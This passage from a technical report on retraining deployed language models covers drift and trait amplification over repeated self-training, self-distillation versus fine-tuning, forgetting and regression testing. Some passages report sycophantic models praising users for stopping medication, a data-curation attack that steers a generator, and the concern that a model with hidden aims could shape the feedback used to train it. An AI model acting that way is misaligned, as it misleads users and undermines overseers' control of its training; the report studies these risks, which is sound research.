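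Selection can also change properties that the score doesn't measure. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator ten times on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, favouring pictures that a classifier labelled confidently. The proportions of the classes became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real pictures made up two-thirds of each training set, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

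They also prove a limit on drift that holds only when the share of baseline data is above (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of samples to choose from. With four samples, that means more than 75%. At 80%, the KL divergence from the baseline distribution never exceeds 1.39 nats. Smaller shares may still keep the model stable, but the proof doesn't cover them.

A toy model shows what they might do. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers open by praising the user's question, so p = 0.10, and that selection doubles the odds of this trait each cycle. Each training set also contains a share λ of fixed old answers, of which 10% have the trait. If the model reproduces its training mixture exactly,

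p_{t+1} = 0.10λ + (1 − λ) · 2p_t / (1 + p_t)

| Old data in each training set | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Fixed, λ = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Fixed, λ = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Fixed, λ = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Resampled from the latest model, λ = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 1 |
| All earlier training sets, in equal amounts | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1 |

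A 10% share of old data slows the trait's spread but hardly limits it. A 50% share holds the trait at a frequency of 0.25, two and a half times the original. Keeping all the earlier training sets limits random error but doesn't cancel a consistent preference, so the trait keeps spreading, but so slowly that it would need more than a thousand cycles to reach 0.9.

The row for resampled data matters most in practice. Fresh answers from the deployed model are good baseline data for a single update, but that update changes the model. If the team samples new baseline answers before each later update, those answers already contain the drift from earlier ones. To keep the baseline fixed across the whole series, the team has to save answers from the original version or keep that version available to answer new prompts.

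The toy model exaggerates the danger in some respects. It treats all queries as one, but when a query has no refined answers, its baseline answers face no competition. It also assumes that users' liking for the trait never changes, but they may tire of praise once every answer contains it. Their tastes could instead move towards what the model already does. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds this possibility to the theory.

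### Towards the refiner's standard

Selection can improve a model as well as distort it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a cycle in which a verifier, such as a person or a stronger model, accepts or rejects each generated example before retraining. It proves for linear regression that the model moves towards the verifier's belief about the right answer. With enough accepted examples, the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence without changing where the model ends up.

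Early gains can therefore reverse. Suppose that users are happiest with answers of 200 words, the model writes 120 and the refiner's edits move answers towards 260. If each cycle closes half of the remaining gap to 260, the average length rises to 190, 225 and 243 words, and eventually to 260. The first update brings the model within 10 words of what users want, and every later one takes it further away. The final answers are still closer to the ideal than the original ones, so the decline would not show up in a comparison with the original model alone.

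In Yi and colleagues' experiments, an image generator that started with only 500 real pictures of digits improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining and came close to a model trained on 60,000. When weaker verifiers did the filtering, performance plateaued early or declined. Over 15 rounds, a small language model that wrote news summaries improved and then levelled off when it was trained only on the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. Without the filter, its score fluctuated around the starting level.

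To sustain improvement over repeated cycles, the filter has to test something relevant. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own outputs for ten generations. They measured compositionality, which is how systematically a language builds complex meanings from simpler parts. Without filtering, it rose at first and then fell, so a team that measured only the first few cycles would have missed the decline. Filtering by success at a task sustained the improvement, but random filtering didn't.

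A bad selection rule can also change what a model produces without lowering its quality. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an attack that corrupted the preferences in 20% of the pairs used to select pictures. Adding a limited amount of real data didn't stop the attack from steering the model, although the pictures still looked good.

### Seven traits over repeated cycles

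The most direct test of whether behaviour grows stronger is *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Roe and colleagues first trained models to show one of seven traits, using a small "seed" dataset:

| Trait | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Bliss | Mystical, emotionally effusive language |
| Misalignment | Harmful advice, such as risky investments |
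| Hopelessness | Despair about itself and the user's chances |
| Lucky | Superstitious optimism |
| Sycophancy | Praise for whatever the user proposes |
| NVIDIA bear | Pessimism about the chipmaker's shares |
| Misanthropy | Cynicism about human nature |

They then used three methods to train successive models, each on the previous model's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning used chat answers to questions about everyday dilemmas. Synthetic document fine-tuning applied the same loss to free-form documents. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

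GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 test prompts. Let s(M_j) be the score after cycle j and s(M_seed) the score of the model trained on the seed data. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if

s(M_j) − s(M_seed) ≥ 15 for some j ≥ 4

The threshold is meant to exclude noise in the scores, and the minimum of four cycles excludes early jumps that don't last.

Both supervised methods restarted each cycle from the initial model, so only the data carried the trait forward. Traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew in only 12 of the 270 document-training runs: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. Chat training gave similarly fragile results. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 examples in each later cycle, but with 26 seed examples it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. With more data, traits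 tended to hold steady, in one experiment for 20 cycles.

Chat runs that had shown amplification usually didn't show it again when repeated. When Roe and colleagues kept the same seed model and changed only the later randomness, 43 of 170 repeats showed amplification, 36 of them for hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, only one of 170 showed it. This was partly because they had chosen seed datasets barely large enough to instil the trait, so many retrained seed models had little of it to amplify.

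Growth also tended to ruin the answers. One lucky model ended up writing almost only emojis, and hopeless models repeated the same apology. These failures are easy to notice, but sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication.

Preference training gave a different result. Each cycle continued from the latest weights, using preferred answers from the latest model and rejected answers from the initial model. Bliss and lucky grew across a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely changed. The judge still rated most answers as coherent, although sentences became much shorter in some runs.

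When each cycle of preference training restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. The exception was a run with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, where the score still stopped rising after the second cycle. DPO penalises movement away from a reference model, which here was the model at the start of each cycle. When each cycle instead continues from the previous cycle's model, the reference moves too, so each cycle can push the trait further. Restarting limits the total movement to what one round of training can produce.

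These experiments left out the central step of a refinement cycle, which is correcting the outputs. A refiner would remove sycophancy if they recognised it as a fault, but strengthen it if they liked agreeable answers. The experiments also used extreme seed examples, mostly small training datasets and no baseline data. They show that copying alone seldom amplifies a trait, but they can't be used to predict what happens when a refiner favours it.

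### The worry about model-written feedback

In 2022, when AI companies began training models on model-written feedback, some alignment researchers warned that the original model's failures could grow. A model giving feedback may approve of faults it shares with the model being trained, and a model hiding harmful aims could influence the feedback used to train it. Keeping people at the centre of the process would reduce that risk but cost more.

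Roe and colleagues' supervised results are reassuring about faults that are only passed along in the training data. They are less informative about a flawed critic, because its judgements select for some behaviours over others. The preference experiments are closer to that case because they systematically favour the model's latest behaviour, and traits did grow in those experiments. None of the experiments tested a model that was trying to influence its own training.

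Always choosing the most likely answer can amplify a bias, even when this choice isn't meant to favor it. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of a dataset of photos of women in healthcare, 67% of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always chooses the likelier label will label every new photo as a nurse. If there are as many new photos as old ones, the nurses' share of the dataset rises to 83%. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities keeps the share at 67%.

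Taori and Hashimoto prove that if people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k, the total bias added over any number of rounds is at most

(m + k)/m · δ

where δ is the largest bias a model can add relative to its training data in one round. With 10% human labels, the total can reach ten times the one-round error, and with 50%, twice. In their experiments with text, toxicity and repetition grew more when the model searched for the likeliest continuation than when it sampled. Gerstgrasser and colleagues likewise found that replacing data did more harm at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. This is another reason to keep several good refinements of an answer rather than only the top-ranked one.

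The direction of drift also depends on the original data, and repetition doesn't always strengthen the initial bias. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran series of 20 generations on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia text, starting from a fresh small model each time. With tweets by US senators, very left-wing or very right-wing datasets led to more neutral text over time. Moderately left-wing data led to text further to the left, and moderately right-wing data led to text that became left-wing.

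Kovač and colleagues also compared 800 subsets of the data and found that higher-quality text generally lost less quality and variety over the generations. When they trained models on all three kinds of text together, only 3 of the 21 statistically significant influences crossed from one kind of text to another. If deployed models behave similarly, drift could build up in one kind of query while responses to other kinds still look fine. But the prompts in this experiment specified which kind of text to write, so the separation may be weaker between similar queries to one assistant.

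### Restarting or continuing

Restarting is safer for repeated preference training, where Roe and colleagues found a large difference between restarting and continuing from the latest weights. They found no such advantage for supervised fine-tuning. Hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 repeats when chat training continued from the latest weights, compared with 20 of 30 when it restarted. Continued document training produced no clear amplification.

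Other evidence gives a weaker reason to restart supervised training. In Jin and Ren's experiments, later fixes undid earlier ones. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiments, restarting worked better than continued training after three rounds, though not after two. Restarting also discards accidental changes to the weights, unless the training data reintroduce them.

Restarting each cycle from the original weights doesn't remove a preference that the data contain. In the toy model, the trait still spreads because the latest model generates the answers that the refiner selects from. A team that restarts therefore still needs to include fixed old data and check the refiner's preferences.

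The team also has to keep its earlier refined outputs, or the restarted model will lose those corrections. Training on all of them each time takes a lot of compute. With 7,000 new refined outputs a month, a year of continued updates uses 84,000 training examples, while restarting every month with everything collected so far uses 546,000, before adding baseline data. Some older answers will also have become wrong, for instance because a returns policy has changed.

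For supervised updates, a reasonable compromise is to keep fine-tuning the same model for a few cycles, then restart from the original weights with all the corrections that are still valid. Comparing the two models also helps identify the cause of any problems. If the restarted model fixes the same errors but behaves better on other queries, the sequence of updates caused the extra damage. If both models have the same unwanted trait, the cause is probably in the data, and the team should examine the refiner before running another cycle.

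## Does training on the model's live samples avoid the forgetting?

Training on live samples often causes less forgetting than SFT on a fixed file of corrections, but it doesn't prevent forgetting. Early studies attributed the difference to the model learning from its own current answers. Later experiments that varied one factor at a time found that who writes the answers has little effect on forgetting. The learning rate and the source of the training targets matter more.

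### One training step

In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a copy of the model with a correction in its prompt scores each word of that answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The correction may be a critique, a refined output or an error message.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B was asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))` and received the feedback "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its upper limit, so the error is the "+ 1". With the feedback in its prompt, the informed copy's predictions differed from the answer around that point and hardly anywhere else.

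For example, suppose that after `range(1, n` the model gives "+" a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 10%, while the informed copy gives them 20% and 80%. As with the KL penalty on baseline data, the gradient on each word's score is the model's probability minus the informed copy's. That is +0.7 for "+" and −0.7 for the bracket, so a training step makes the bracket more likely. If, earlier in the line, the model and the informed copy both give 60% to `list` and 40% to another correct way of writing it, the gradient there is zero. SFT on a refined answer containing `list` would instead push its probability towards 100%, even though the alternative is also correct.

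If c is the correction and π̄ the informed copy, the loss for a query x is

L(θ) = average over answers y from πθ(· | x) of Σ_t KL(π̄(· | x, c, y_<t) ‖ πθ(· | x, y_<t))

where y_<t is the part of the answer before word t. Some versions reverse the order of the two distributions. Training doesn't change the informed copy directly. Its weights either stay frozen or follow the model's slowly, through a moving average:

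w̄ ← (1 − α) w̄ + α w

Here w̄ and w are the weights of the informed copy and the model. A frozen copy has α = 0.

The method therefore differs from SFT on refined outputs in two ways. The model writes the answers during training, and the targets are whole distributions instead of single words. The example with `list` depends only on the distributions, so it would work equally well on a fixed answer.

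### The early evidence

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct separately on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The informed copy had an expert answer to each query in its prompt. They compared this method with SFT on the same expert answers and with two other methods, re-invocation and DFT. Re-invocation adds a second stage after SFT, in which the original model scores the new model's answers to general prompts. DFT reweights the fixed answers to imitate training on live ones. In the table, "general" is the average score on six benchmarks unrelated to the training task.

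| Training | Chemistry | General | Tool use | General | Medicine | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| SFT, then re-invocation | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

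Self-distillation produced the largest gains on every task and lowered the average score on general capabilities by at most one point. But after chemistry training, instruction following fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, which a gain in programming partly offset in the average. With SFT, instruction following fell to 35.3%. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on all three tasks in turn, the model kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with SFT it lost each one as soon as training moved to the next task.

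Re-invocation works like adding baseline data after the update, and it recovered between 45% and 81% of what SFT had lost. The study did not test SFT with baseline data mixed in from the start. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, such a mixture removed about nine-tenths of the forgetting, so the advantage of training on live samples over a well-designed SFT update may be smaller than the table shows.

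Self-distillation also taught new facts better than SFT. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%.

Results for Olmo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model, are relevant when refined outputs contain only a final answer. SFT on medical answers without reasoning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%. But a team can't rely on self-distillation to preserve reasoning, because in Kim and colleagues' work on mathematics it removed useful exploratory reasoning.

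### Against SFT on refined answers

Hübotter and colleagues made the comparison closest to this report's subject. They trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems with SDPO, their version of self-distillation. The informed copy's prompt contained error messages, failed tests and, if there was one, a successful attempt by the model itself. For comparison, they had the initial informed copy write new answers and used the successful ones for SFT, which is essentially ILF's method.

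| Training | Programming | Instruction following | Hard user requests | Creative writing | Knowledge | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| SFT on the informed copy's answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

SFT achieved about 70% of SDPO's gain and lost 2.1 points on the other tests, compared with 1.1 for SDPO. More than half of that difference came from creative writing, and SFT did slightly better on instruction following. All three methods made the model worse at creative writing and hard requests. The programming scores come from the training problems, and Adhinarta and colleagues' tests showed that SDPO's gains on those problems don't carry over to new ones.

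The comparison can't isolate the effect of live samples because SDPO, unlike SFT, also used whole distributions as targets and an informed copy that improved during training. Shenfeld and colleagues came closer on tool use by training the model to match the informed copy's distributions on a fixed set of answers that the copy had written. This worked better than SFT on expert answers but worse than live training. However, they measured performance on the new task, not forgetting.

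### Does it matter who writes the answers?

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet et al., 2026) varied these choices separately in 1,200 training runs, using Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 3 3B on five tasks. Either the model or the informed copy wrote the answers used for training. The runs also varied the direction of the KL divergence, the learning rate and how quickly the informed copy followed the model.

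General benchmark scores changed by a median of less than one point depending on who wrote the answers. The choice of writer had a larger effect on learning when the new task contradicted the model's habits. Two tasks were designed to do this, one by using base-nine arithmetic and the other by rotating the compass 90 degrees. On these tasks, answers from the informed copy added a median of eight points. The model's own answers stayed close to its old behaviour, so training on them seldom reached the points where the new behaviour was needed. Many corrections in a product also contradict the model's habits, as when a new returns policy replaces one the model states confidently.

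In most settings, self-distillation forgot less than SFT that had learned the same amount (17 of 20 settings for Qwen and 14 of 20 for Ministral). But SFT reached the highest accuracy on most tasks, and in doing so lost 3 to 21 points on general benchmarks. A team that has to fix a fault completely may therefore prefer SFT with baseline data.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for distillation on an arithmetic puzzle. At the same learning rate, off-policy training forgot slightly less than on-policy training in nearly every comparison, but the learning rate had a much larger effect. In one setting, lowering it removed most of the forgetting while accuracy on the puzzle stayed about the same. This raises a doubt about the earlier studies, because Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by its accuracy on the new task. Some of the forgetting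 they found with SFT may therefore come from the learning rate chosen for it.

The source of the targets can cancel the benefit of live samples. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with SFT or reinforcement learning. Each trained model then served as a teacher, scoring the live answers of a fresh copy of the original model. They also tested self-distillation with a reference solution in the prompt. The table gives changes in percentage points.

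| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, maths | Other tasks | Qwen3 8B, maths | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.79 | −4.50 | +16.00 | −2.83 |
| Reinforcement learning | +6.48 | +0.23 | +14.07 | +0.75 |
| Live answers, SFT-trained teacher | +2.21 | −2.72 | +13.02 | −4.14 |
| Live answers, RL-trained teacher | +6.17 | −0.24 | +14.16 | +0.75 |
| Live answers, reference solution in prompt | −0.62 | −0.47 | −3.01 | −0.05 |

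Qwen3 8B forgot more when trained with an SFT-trained teacher than it did under SFT, even though it generated every training answer itself. With a reference solution in the prompt instead, the models forgot almost nothing but also learned nothing. Xu and colleagues used pretrained models without chat training, which may be worse than a deployed assistant at using such a solution.

### When live training fails

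Forgetting can also build up over several updates. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the first stage, SDPO had raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, SDPO's mathematics accuracy had fallen back to 34.4%, and its tool-use accuracy was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

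A fast-moving informed copy made this worse. With α at 5%, the model's performance collapsed after the third stage and stayed near zero. When the informed copy follows the model closely, it picks up the model's accidental changes and then teaches them back to the model. Hübotter and colleagues likewise found that training diverged when the copy had no lag. In mathematics training alone, Wang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by updating the informed copy only once every ten steps. At the same overall update rate, this raised the average score over five benchmarks from 65.3% to 71.8%.

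Freezing the copy permanently is safer but can limit learning. In Zuin and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the new task rose with α and then fell. For chemistry and tool use with Qwen, a frozen copy was nearly the best. For base-nine arithmetic, an updated copy gained 42 points more than a frozen one but lost 0.6 points on general benchmarks. At the fastest update rate they tried, 25%, Qwen's accuracy on every task was no higher than before training. These differences help explain why earlier papers disagreed about whether to update the informed copy.

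Including reasoning in the targets increased the damage in mathematics and science, where the reasoning was long, but helped with tool use, where it was short and followed a fixed format. Performance dropped most on tasks moderately similar to the training data and mostly improved on very similar and very different ones. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 62.9% to between 58.7% and 61.6% after SDPO training on any of the four subjects, even with a frozen copy. A team should therefore test queries close to the corrected ones as well as distant skills.

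Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the relation between KL divergence and forgetting. Let P be the distribution of answers that the informed copy's targets lead to. Let Q be the distribution closest to π0 that succeeds equally often. Then

KL(P ‖ π0) = KL(Q ‖ π0) + KL(P ‖ Q)

The last term measures movement that success doesn't require. In the earlier example of ten equally likely correct answers, an informed copy that gives only the answer in its prompt adds 2.3 nats of unnecessary movement. Sampling answers from the live model changes where this pressure applies but doesn't remove it. Divergence predicts forgetting only loosely in language models, so the identity explains why extra forgetting is likely but can't be used to estimate how much to expect.

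### Narrow corrections

In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) prove that self-distillation can avoid forgetting under stricter conditions. They represent reasoning as a path through a network of states. Most steps are routine, such as rearranging an equation, and a few are decisive. The hint names only the decisive steps. Self-distillation then changes the model's choices only at those steps, while SFT on a full solution changes its choices at every step.

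If a new task needs different routine steps from an old one, SFT overwrites the old steps. For example, if the model solved the old task by ten equally likely paths and seven conflict with the new solutions, then with enough SFT, success on the old task falls to at most about 30% of its former level. Self-distillation doesn't change the routine steps, so old tasks keep their guaranteed success rate however many new tasks follow.

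The proof assumes that related tasks never need different decisive steps from the same state, which excludes a correction that reverses an earlier decision. It also assumes that the model already handles routine steps well. Self-distillation leaves any mistakes in those steps in place, whereas SFT can correct them. In a supporting experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned algebra and then probability, and it kept its algebra under self-distillation but not under SFT. Each hint changed the targets at only one faulty step, and the researchers capped the size of the change. The result is therefore better evidence for small, local corrections than for self-distillation in general.

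A method in *Learning from Evolving Errors* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques in a similar way. When the model fails a mathematics problem, a generator reads the reference solution, quotes the model's first wrong step and writes advice on fixing it without giving the final answer. The informed copy gets this advice in its prompt instead of the full solution, and the model trains only on the part of its answer from the wrong step to the point where the copy's disagreement fades. The model then tries again with the advice. If it fails, the generator writes new advice, for up to three rounds.

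This raised the average scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics by up to 3.6 points over the best alternative, while scores on two other tests stayed near their original level. Training lasted only 100 steps with LoRA at a low learning rate, which probably helped limit forgetting.

### Keeping the fixed answer

If whole distributions provide much of the benefit, a team could use them on a fixed refined output and skip live sampling. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this. Their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, puts the reference answer y\* in the informed copy's prompt and matches the copy's distributions along that same answer:

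L(θ) = average over t of KL(π̄(· | x, y\*, y\*_<t) ‖ πθ(· | x, y\*_<t))

SFT is the special case in which the informed copy gives each word of y\* a probability of 100%. In practice, the copy often leaves some probability for alternatives, such as "mass" instead of "weight". At positions where the copy was unsure, Qwen2.5 3B gave the reference word an average probability of 94% after SFT, compared with 86% after the new method.

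The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where "general" is the average of five benchmarks.

| Training | Tool use | General | Recent news | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 66.0 | 0.3 | 66.0 |
| SFT | 66.0 | 64.0 | 48.3 | 60.5 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 35.1 | 66.0 | 5.8 | 65.1 |
| Gold-Conditioned Distillation | 67.0 | 64.8 | 45.8 | 61.9 |

The new method caused about one point less forgetting than SFT and taught the model about as much. On Qwen2.5 3B, it improved tool use by 5.5 points more than SFT but preserved almost no more general ability. It is a small improvement on SFT and does not replace baseline data.

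The live method hardly learned the news, and changing its learning rate didn't help much. Shenfeld and colleagues reported 89% for new facts, but their setup was different, which may explain the gap. Their informed copy had both the source article and the answer in its prompt, and they generated about 100 questions per article. Zhu and colleagues had 400 training questions and gave the copy only the answer. When a fact is new to the model, its live answer is usually wrong from the start, and a short reference answer gives the copy little basis for correcting the rest. Refined outputs that supply new facts one at a time are probably closer to Zhu and colleagues' setup.

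### Costs and requirements

Shenfeld and colleagues report that live training took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long, because the model has to generate an answer at every step. Live training compares better if the refined outputs don't exist yet. Hübotter and colleagues' SFT run needed twice as many generated answers as SDPO, because both the model and the informed copy had to generate them. Gold-Conditioned Distillation needs no generation during training, but it still runs a second copy of the model on every example.

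The model must also be able to use the correction. On chemistry, self-distillation scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but four points higher with the 7-billion model and seven points higher with the 14-billion model. A team can check whether its model can do this before training by putting the corrections in the prompt and measuring how often the answers improve. On tool use, putting expert answers in the prompt raised the 7-billion model's accuracy from 42% to 100%.

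In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, adding the model's original attempt to that prompt, which already contained the feedback and a successful solution, lowered final accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5% because it biased the copy towards the attempt. Models can also learn phrases that make sense only when the correction is in the prompt, such as "Based on the text...". Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed these by leaving the first few words of each answer out of the loss.

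Stored critiques also go out of date as the model's mistakes change, which makes them harder for a product team to use. To get specific criticism, the team needs a source that can assess each new answer, such as a test suite or a model acting as critic.

Finally, the team needs control of the training code and access to the model's word probabilities. A fine-tuning service that accepts only finished pairs of queries and answers can't run the method. Such a service does let people read and filter every target before training, which isn't possible in live training because the model writes the answers as it trains.

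## How are regressions on untouched queries measured and reduced?

Live training and SFT can both break answers that nobody meant to change, so a team has to compare the updated model with the deployed one before releasing it. Average scores can hide negative flips, which are right answers that become wrong after the update. If both models are tested on the same 10,000 queries and the update corrects 600 answers but breaks 400, accuracy still rises by two percentage points.

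### The negative flip rate

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured such losses with the negative flip rate (NFR), the share of all N test queries that are negative flips:

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[π0 is right on query i and πθ is wrong]

In the example it is 4%. The positive flip rate is 6%, and the change in accuracy is the difference between the two.

Yan and colleagues found flips in image classifiers even when the method did not change. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those disagreements split evenly, replacing one network with the other gives an NFR of 5.2% and no change in accuracy.

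A weak model has fewer right answers to lose, and an accurate replacement has fewer wrong ones to give. To compare updates fairly, Yan and colleagues therefore divide the NFR by the rate that two models with unrelated errors would produce:

relative NFR = NFR / (old accuracy × new error rate)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 82% in the example, unrelated errors would give an NFR of 0.80 × 0.18 = 14.4%, so the relative NFR is 28%. Yan and colleagues trained an image classifier twice with different seeds and measured a relative NFR of 30%. A light update that starts from π0's own weights should have a much lower relative NFR.

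Both models have to answer the same queries, or there are no flips to count. This pairing also makes the accuracy comparison more precise. With b queries gained and c lost, the usual test for a change in accuracy, McNemar's test, is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here z is 200/√1,000 = 6.3, and chance alone rarely produces a value above about 2. The standard error of the two-point gain is 0.32 points. If each model had answered its own random sample of 10,000 queries, the standard error would be 0.55 points, and each model would need about three times as many queries to match the paired result. But the test only detects a change in the average. With 400 queries gained and 400 lost, z is zero, so the team has to report the NFR as well.

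### Flips caused by random sampling

A chat model usually samples its words at random, so it can answer the same query correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next without any update. If π0 answers a query correctly with probability p, two runs produce an apparent negative flip with probability p(1 − p), which is 9% when p is 0.9 and 25% when p is 0.5.

Suppose π0 always gets 70% of the test queries right, gets another 20% right four times in five, and never gets the remaining 10% right. Comparing two runs of π0 gives an NFR of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.2%, so an update with an NFR of 4% on these queries has probably broken far fewer than 4% of the answers. The team should run π0 twice and use the flip rate between the runs as the baseline. Always choosing the most likely word removes most of the noise, but then the tested answers are not the kind that users receive.

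To find out which queries got worse, the team needs several answers to each from both the old and new models. If a query's success rate falls from 90% to 50%, comparing one answer from each model shows a drop only 45% of the time. With 20 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, so a 40-point drop is about three standard errors. But among 10,000 queries whose success rates didn't change, about 200 would show a drop of more than two standard errors by chance. The team should therefore generate fresh answers to every query it flags before concluding that the update made the answers worse.

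The same randomness exaggerates the benefit of the update on corrected queries. A team picks these queries because π0 answered them badly, but some of those bad answers were due to chance. If π0 normally gets a query right 80% of the time, asking it again would appear to fix the query 80% of the time. The team should compare the updated model with new answers from π0 to the same queries, not with the failures that put those queries in the training set.

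### How many queries to test

The chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that affects a share r of queries is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

for a random sample of n. When r is one in 1,000, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 queries. For other small rates, n is roughly 3/r, so a failure that affects one query in 10,000 needs about 30,000.

If a team finds no failures in 3,000 queries, it can rule out only a failure rate above one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in 2025, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so a failure that reached even one in 1,000 of them would affect half a million people.

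One bad answer is also easy to dismiss as noise. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least five examples of a one-in-1,000 failure, the team needs about 9,200 random queries. If it already suspects a rare type of query, collecting 100 queries of that type takes much less effort than waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. With either method, the grader has to recognise the failure.

### Forgetting in published training pipelines

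Multiple-choice benchmarks produce another kind of false flip, because a model can guess correctly before an update and incorrectly afterwards. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues corrected for this when they measured what published models had forgotten in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025). They counted each question separately because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

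Their correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. There is then one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, so a model with accuracy a gets (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. A flip due to chance needs a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it:

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

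F is the NFR, the raw share of questions that went from right to wrong. The correction needs only the two accuracies and the number of options.

Harmon and colleagues give the example of a four-option test on which accuracy drops from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. They say forgetting is "about 6%" after correcting for lucky guesses, but their formula gives 8%. Lucky guesses make up 0.20/3 = 6.7% of the answers before training, and 30% of that is 2%, which is subtracted from the raw 10%.

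The example also assumes that no wrong answer became right, which is unlikely for a model that guesses. If the model learned nothing new and guessed afresh each time, the same drop in accuracy would come from 15% of answers becoming wrong and 5% becoming right. The formula then gives 13%, close to the 13.3% of answers that the model actually forgot, because two errors nearly cancel. The formula removes too few lucky guesses, since a model that guesses again will be wrong 75% of the time rather than 30%, and it misses forgotten answers that the new model happens to guess correctly.

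Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks with nearly 100 subdomains.

| Type of training | Answers forgotten | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
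| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Moderate to high in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | Low | Low |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | Varied | Varied |

Larger models generally forgot less. SFT and reinforcement learning had similar effects, so Harmon and colleagues didn't report them separately. This similarity seems to conflict with the controlled comparisons in which reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, but Harmon and colleagues' models also differed in their data, size and starting point.

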